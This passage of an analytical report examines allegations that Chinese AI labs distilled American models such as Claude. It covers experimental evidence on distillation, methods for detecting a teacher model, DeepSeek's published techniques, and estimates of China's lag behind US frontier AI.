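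The list for Moonshot also has odd entries. It includes GPT-3, which was long obsolete, and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on, so using it requires no deception.

The agencies also wrote that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. Randy Xian, the Moonshot employee who joked about training a model in 15 days, was counting from July 1, according to Shen, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the Global Times, mentions a temporary American restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's best models, which may explain the difference. If foreign customers got access on July 1, Xian's count is right for them, but a lab using false identities might not have had to wait.

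Collecting the data would not have taken long. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged nearly 700,000 exchanges a day, and a typical fine-tuning set has on the order of a million prompts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Fine-tuning on a million answers takes little compute compared with pre-training.

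Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning is only the start of a long process of filtering data, generating more of it and running reinforcement learning. He concludes that Fable 5 likely had no impact on K3. A late round of fine-tuning could still have fit into 37 days, and perhaps into 15 as a patch on a nearly finished model. The older Claude models on the agencies' list had much more time to make a difference.

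### What experiments show

The best public example of what distillation can do comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on two sets of competition-style math problems (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
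|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA and AIME, so a single benchmark can make distillation look much better than it is. Epoch AI found that distillation needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary training on GPQA, and hundreds of times less or more on MATH.

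Across a broader range of skills, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut compute needs several-fold. The other evidence is patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. Users preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time over GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that was probably distilled from it. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

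A several-fold saving in compute would still be large. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier estimate for smuggled chips, a threefold saving is worth nearly six months of growth and a fivefold saving more than eight. That is longer than the whole lag. But it almost certainly overstates what China gained from unauthorized distillation, because it compares having a good teacher model with having none. A Chinese lab without access to Claude could still learn from its own models or other Chinese labs' models. American labs also distill their own best models, so some of the benefit goes to both sides.

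The Qwen results also overstate, in one respect, how well distilling Claude or GPT would normally work. The Qwen models learned from R1's full reasoning, but Claude and GPT normally show customers at most a summary of theirs.

Modern labs rarely stop at distillation, so how well it combines with reinforcement learning (RL) matters. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared small models trained on the same math questions with distillation, RL, or both. RL alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by RL beat both.

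Their explanation is that distillation makes a model try a wider range of solutions, including some it would almost never have found by itself. This raises the chance that at least one of many attempts is right, even if the first attempt is often wrong. RL then makes the successful solutions more common, so a lab with excellent RL can still gain from another model's answers. The researchers could test the combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, about a thousandth of K3's size, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in frontier models.

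### Detecting a teacher

Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs. This is some evidence that Chinese labs trained on American models' answers, but a model can also learn the name from the large amount of text by and about Claude on the web.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a better test in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. It takes a possible teacher's answers and measures their average surprisal per token, which is higher when a model gives the text a lower probability, under both the suspect model and an earlier version of it. The score is the earlier version's surprisal minus the suspect's, and the candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher.

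The test identified the right teacher for all 19 small models that the researchers distilled themselves and for all seven public models that had learned from R1. When the researchers removed R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers, the test got none of the seven right. This is a serious obstacle to using the test for closed American models, because outsiders usually can't get their full reasoning. It is also harder to tell whether a model learned from any of the candidate teachers at all. On that question, the test was right in 83 percent of controlled cases when the researchers had calibrated it on the same teacher, and in about 61 percent when they had not. Guessing would be right half the time.

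Rawat and colleagues then tried the method on the original R1. It ranked OpenAI's o1 and an Alibaba model among R1's likeliest teachers. R1 also showed a strong preference for unusual typographic characters, a habit of o1. But the signal was more than twelve times as strong as in models the researchers had trained on o1's answers. This suggests that something else contributed, perhaps the much older DeepSeek model they used for comparison. The researchers call these results preliminary, and one of them works at OpenAI. The same method also ranked R1 among the likeliest teachers of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, though the researchers had no suitable earlier version of those models for comparison.

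A provider could do better with its own logs. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained 50 small models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. They identified every distilled model and mislabeled none of the others. The method requires questions the suspect was trained on, a similar training procedure and enough money to train all the comparison models, which would be very expensive for a model like K3.

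Still, Anthropic has the logs and anyone can download K3. Even an imperfect published test of this kind would be more convincing than another tally of accounts. Anthropic's attribution in February relied on network and account data, which can show who asked the questions but not how the answers were used.

### Is distillation becoming less important?

Lambert thinks distillation matters less now that labs have scaled up RL. Before that, fine-tuning on good answers accounted for a much larger share of a model's gains over its base. In RL, the model has to learn from its own attempts, so a lab can't simply buy them from Anthropic, and generating them takes most of the compute. Claude could grade the attempts, but Lambert considers such grading messy and too expensive with a model like Fable. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He expects distillation to help most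 when a lab enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and needs some good examples to start from. He doubts that it is a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' later training phases.

CNAS argues that the Chinese labs are capable firms in a fierce market, so distilling American models would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it did not help them. It also quotes a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who said Chinese companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". CNAS notes that China has a less developed industry for expert-written data and RL tasks, which may mean that its labs get such material from American models instead.

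The CNAS argument is good evidence that distillation is worth something, but not that it is worth a lot, because the answers are cheap. At $15 per million tokens, the price Anthropic has charged for output from its mid-priced models, all the answers MiniMax collected would have cost about $2 million to $5 million, or less through bulk subscriptions. A lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on compute would sensibly pay that for a modest improvement. Lambert and CNAS can therefore both be right, and Lambert himself says that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model.

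CNAS explains why nobody can determine how large the effect is. Measuring it properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the American answers and once without. Outsiders lack the base model, the training data and the full set of extracted answers, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because Chinese labs copied the skills that are easiest to extract or because they spent their limited compute on the skills that customers pay for.

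Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic introduced new safeguards against distillation in October. These may partly test Lambert's view. If they work and Chinese progress slows noticeably in the skills where Claude is strongest, that view will look less plausible.

### Beijing's answer and the bill in Congress

On September 9, China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts on them. It described distillation as a common, neutral technique by which models learn from one another, which is closer to defending the practice than denying it. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

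The state-run Global Times complained that the advisory offered no evidence. That is mostly fair, since the agencies listed models and skills but published no logs. The newspaper also repeated the Commerce Ministry's July countercharge that many American companies distill Chinese models. Some do, but Chinese labs publish their weights for others to use, while Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese labs.

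The US government has so far talked about distillation more than it has acted on it. As of October, it had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List over distillation. Foreign firms on that Commerce Department list need a license to receive American technology. The main bill on distillation, H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the government to identify and punish firms that extract American models' abilities without permission. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 on April 22, 2026, a week after its introduction, but it does not appear to have become law. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

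A milder House bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance for companies. Johnson (2026) writes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open models. Both bills will lapse if they don't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

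## Published research, talent and the distance from the frontier

Chinese labs publish much more about how they build models than OpenAI or Anthropic do. Their papers are the best evidence of Chinese innovation, because other researchers can test whether the methods work.

### What was new in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek's main inventions save memory and compute. A language model uses every earlier token to generate the next one. To avoid repeating work, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. In long texts, these lists take up much of a chip's memory. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, stores a short compressed list and reconstructs the keys and values from it. In V3, the compressed list has 576 numbers per token in each layer of the model, where ordinary attention of the same size would need 32,768. DeepSeek reported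 that V2 needed 93.3 percent less memory for this storage than its previous large model.

V2 and V3 are also mixture-of-experts models, a design that Google researchers developed years earlier. Many of their layers are divided into small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. V2 has 236 billion weights and uses 21 billion for each token. V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion, or about an eighteenth, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025).

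DeepSeek made the experts smaller and found a better way to spread tokens evenly among them. The usual method penalizes uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bonus that affects only which tokens are routed to it. After each training step, the software lowers the bonus of experts that got too many tokens and raises it for those that got too few.

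Probably the most widely copied idea is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that DeepSeek published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the software compares each answer with the rest of the group:

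advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one of the four is right, its advantage rises to about 1.7, so a rare success has a bigger effect. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact numbers depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Using the sample standard deviation, the advantages in the first example are ±0.87.

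GRPO has known flaws. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. Some researchers leave the division out, but then the model learns less from its rare successes on hard questions. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a math test, PPO with the usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but carefully tuned PPO did almost as well. So GRPO's main benefit is that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to use.

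### R1-Zero and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, directly from V3's base model. It skipped supervised fine-tuning, so the model had no worked solutions to imitate. During training, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple programs checked the final answer and the format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME math problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The first version of the paper gave 71.0 percent instead of 77.9, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) also gives 71.0.

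R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Human annotators and V3 rewrote some of it more clearly, and DeepSeek used the results as the first training examples for R1. By DeepSeek's account, the examples of reasoning came from its own model. If so, a lab with a strong base model doesn't need answers from American models to train a reasoning model.

DeepSeek's famously low training cost is mostly that of V3. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. About 96 percent of that was for pre-training. The figure leaves out earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek stated at the time, and it doesn't cover salaries or the purchase of chips. Training R1 on top of V3 cost another $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

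Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted DeepSeek's $6 million training figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, but objected to comparing it with the billions that American companies spend in total. He put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a somewhat better model, at a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which he valued at around $1 billion. DeepSeek was therefore probably honest about the $6 million, but that figure covers one successful training run and is a poor guide to the cost of building a lab capable of one.

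### What a paper can prove

DeepSeek published its method for R1, so other labs could test it. Hugging Face engineer Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, told Scientific American that other labs' replications suggest the method is good enough to work without training on answers from OpenAI's models. Another referee, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, said DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

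Replicating DeepSeek's results took some work, though. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. Their first attempt, using plain GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored only 30 percent on AIME, compared with the 47 percent DeepSeek had reported. They reached 50 percent after making four changes of their own. DeepSeek's paper evidently left out some important details, but its central claim held up.

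Papers are much weaker evidence about where training data came from. DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data. During the *Nature* review in 2025, its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They also said they had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall said he couldn't be completely sure.

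The denial is plausible but narrow. It covers reasoning examples from OpenAI, so it leaves open whether DeepSeek used other kinds of answers or other companies' models, and it doesn't apply to later versions of R1. The AI-written pages may also have helped R1-Zero, because RL works by finding and reinforcing good solutions that the base model can already produce. But OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek can't have picked up much of it from the web. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critique of the paper on Springer Nature Communities, calls for journals to require structured documentation of training data, which would at least put such claims on the record.

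A paper also cannot show that its idea was new to everyone. American labs keep most of their methods secret, so some may already have been using similar techniques. The secrecy also makes it hard to rule out that an idea leaked from one of them, though nobody has presented evidence of a leak behind latent attention or GRPO.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described originality as the company's purpose. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, half a year before R1, he said the real gap was between originality and imitation, rather than the year or two by which people say China is behind. He thought China had enough money but lacked the confidence to do original work. He said latent attention began with one young researcher's personal interest, and the company then had a team work on it for several months. Founders often tell such stories, but this one is consistent with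 DeepSeek's papers.

### What the experts concluded

Amodei thought DeepSeek's V3 deserved the excitement that R1 received. He called V3 "the real innovation" and praised its handling of the key-value cache and its use of mixture of experts. He thought R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's o1, which was cheap to do when small amounts of reinforcement learning produced large gains. He also considered V3's cost normal. He reasoned that if the cost of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, and V3 was about half as good in compute terms as American models from a year earlier, it should cost about an eighth as much.

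Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called DeepSeek's work "extremely good engineering" and probably the best he had seen from China, but saw "no actual new scientific advance" in it, according to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work’ out of China*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that DeepSeek had come up with new ideas and built them on other people's open work, including Meta's Llama models. He concluded that open models were overtaking closed ones and considered the winner's nationality irrelevant.

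All three had commercial reasons to hold their views, since Amodei and Hassabis sell closed models and Meta was giving Llama away. Lambert, who builds open models at a nonprofit, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026. In Shao's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*, he calls them very good fast followers that see something like o1 is possible, then work hard to build an excellent and cheaper version. He expects the next new paradigm to come from a company like OpenAI. Some Chinese industry leaders told his group privately that schooling that rewards memorization would keep China from developing a more inventive research culture.

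Much of this disagreement is about words, but some is about facts. Latent attention was a new technique, which some people call a scientific advance and others call engineering. The factual dispute is over how much chip shortages affected DeepSeek. Amodei thought that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American labs and that export controls were not the main reason it innovated. Liang had said in 2024 that his problem was chip bans, not money. Both could be partly right, because 50,000 chips were plenty for training V3 but far too few for what American labs were planning next.

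Hassabis also said that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was more efficient than DeepSeek's model, but Google had not published the training costs needed to check this. The team behind ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, considered R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1", according to a comment on the LessWrong post *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls*. Amodei's essay doesn't discuss R1-Zero. This is a gap in his argument, because publicly showing that RL works without worked examples went beyond replicating o1, even if OpenAI already knew this privately.

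### Other Chinese labs, and who borrows from whom

Other Chinese labs besides DeepSeek have produced original results. In February 2025, Moonshot showed how to train large language models with Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights). The American researcher Keller Jordan had developed Muon and tested it on small models. Moonshot made two adjustments and found that Muon matched AdamW, the standard optimizer, with about 52 percent of the compute. It later used a modified Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

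Alibaba's Qwen team won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main AI conferences, for a small change to attention. Models tend to waste attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is. The researchers added a gate after the attention step, which reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. They tested more than 30 variants on models with up to 15 billion parameters.

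The 2026 models are harder to judge. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and scaling01 found it level with Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Lambert thought V4 was so intricate that some of its methods might work only with DeepSeek's own hardware and data. Other Chinese labs told him that they test DeepSeek's ideas and sometimes find that one doesn't improve their models, which they would have no way to find out if they were merely copying.

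Chinese and American developers both borrow from each other's open work. In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT from Meta's Llama 2 13B. They adapted it to military questions using about 100,000 dialogue records. Meta had released the model's weights, so the researchers didn't need to steal them, but its terms prohibited military use. ChatBIT is good evidence that American open models help the Chinese military, but it shows almost nothing about how Chinese frontier models were developed.

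In 2025, Nvidia released OpenReasoning-Nemotron, a family of models it made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on millions of solutions written by R1. The American nonprofit Ai2 based Olmo 3's RL method on GRPO and took improvements from DAPO. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen. These cases meet one of the tests for real innovation, that Americans adopt Chinese methods. Adoption by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would be the best evidence, but they rarely publish enough to tell.

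### Where the researchers trained

In April 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published a study of the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. Of the 201 whose career records they found, more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation, often for just a year. This supports Huang's emphasis on Chinese talent and fits less well with Hannas and Chang's emphasis on returning scientists. But a few senior people with American training could matter more than dozens of junior colleagues, and researchers who stay in China still read American papers.

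China still loses many of its best researchers. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, looked in late 2025 at 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. DeepSeek's home-trained staff therefore look more like the product of a university system large enough to supply both countries than the result of a mass return from the United States.

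### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index that accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. American models have led the index since 2023, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Newer figures for the gap are mostly lower, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Comparison | Index | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
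| Best open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | Epoch | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3 and the American models closest to it, July 2026 | Epoch (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Long-run Chinese and American trends, July 2026 | Epoch | 6.1 months |
| Kimi K3 and the American models closest to it, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Epoch AI's figure is for open-weight models from any country, though most of the leading ones are Chinese. Agent tasks and short coding problems account for 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

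Even the longer estimates may be too short, because they compare released models, and American labs test for longer before release and hold back some of their strongest systems. The estimates also measure how long ago an American model reached K3's level. In a forward-looking estimate, scaling01 expected Moonshot to need about eight and a half months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026.

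A steady lag is consistent with both copying and ordinary catching up, and the speed of improvement doesn't distinguish between them either. Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, which might reflect distillation. But they might also have trained hard for the skills the index measures, and scaling01 may have chosen the two fastest-growing labs after seeing their results.

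Comparing Chinese labs with one another is more informative. The technology newsletter Interconnected argues that independent labs distill because they lack data, while labs inside large companies can use data from the rest of the business. Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba weakens that distinction, but labs still seem to differ a lot in how much they distill. Anthropic detected more than 20 times as many exchanges with Claude from Moonshot as from DeepSeek. Yet in late 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch's index and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.6, a difference well within the margin of error. In April 2026, the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within two points of one another. If distilling Claude were decisive, the labs that did it more should probably have pulled ahead. This evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic's counts are incomplete.

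### Does it matter who invents it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the contest over inventions gets too much attention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power when a country spreads them through its whole economy, which takes decades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of chemistry and other new science, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits America's large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools into one industry after another. In earlier work he found that China scores much lower on adopting technology than on inventing it.

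If Ding is right, a few months' lag at the frontier matters little, however China got that close. Adoption by Chinese hospitals, factories and small firms matters more, and free open-weight models should help with that. The best reason to doubt that Ding's pattern will hold is Amodei's argument that AI systems can help build better AI systems, so even a temporary lead might become a lasting one. Ding's historical cases can't settle this, because earlier technologies such as the electric motor didn't help design their successors.
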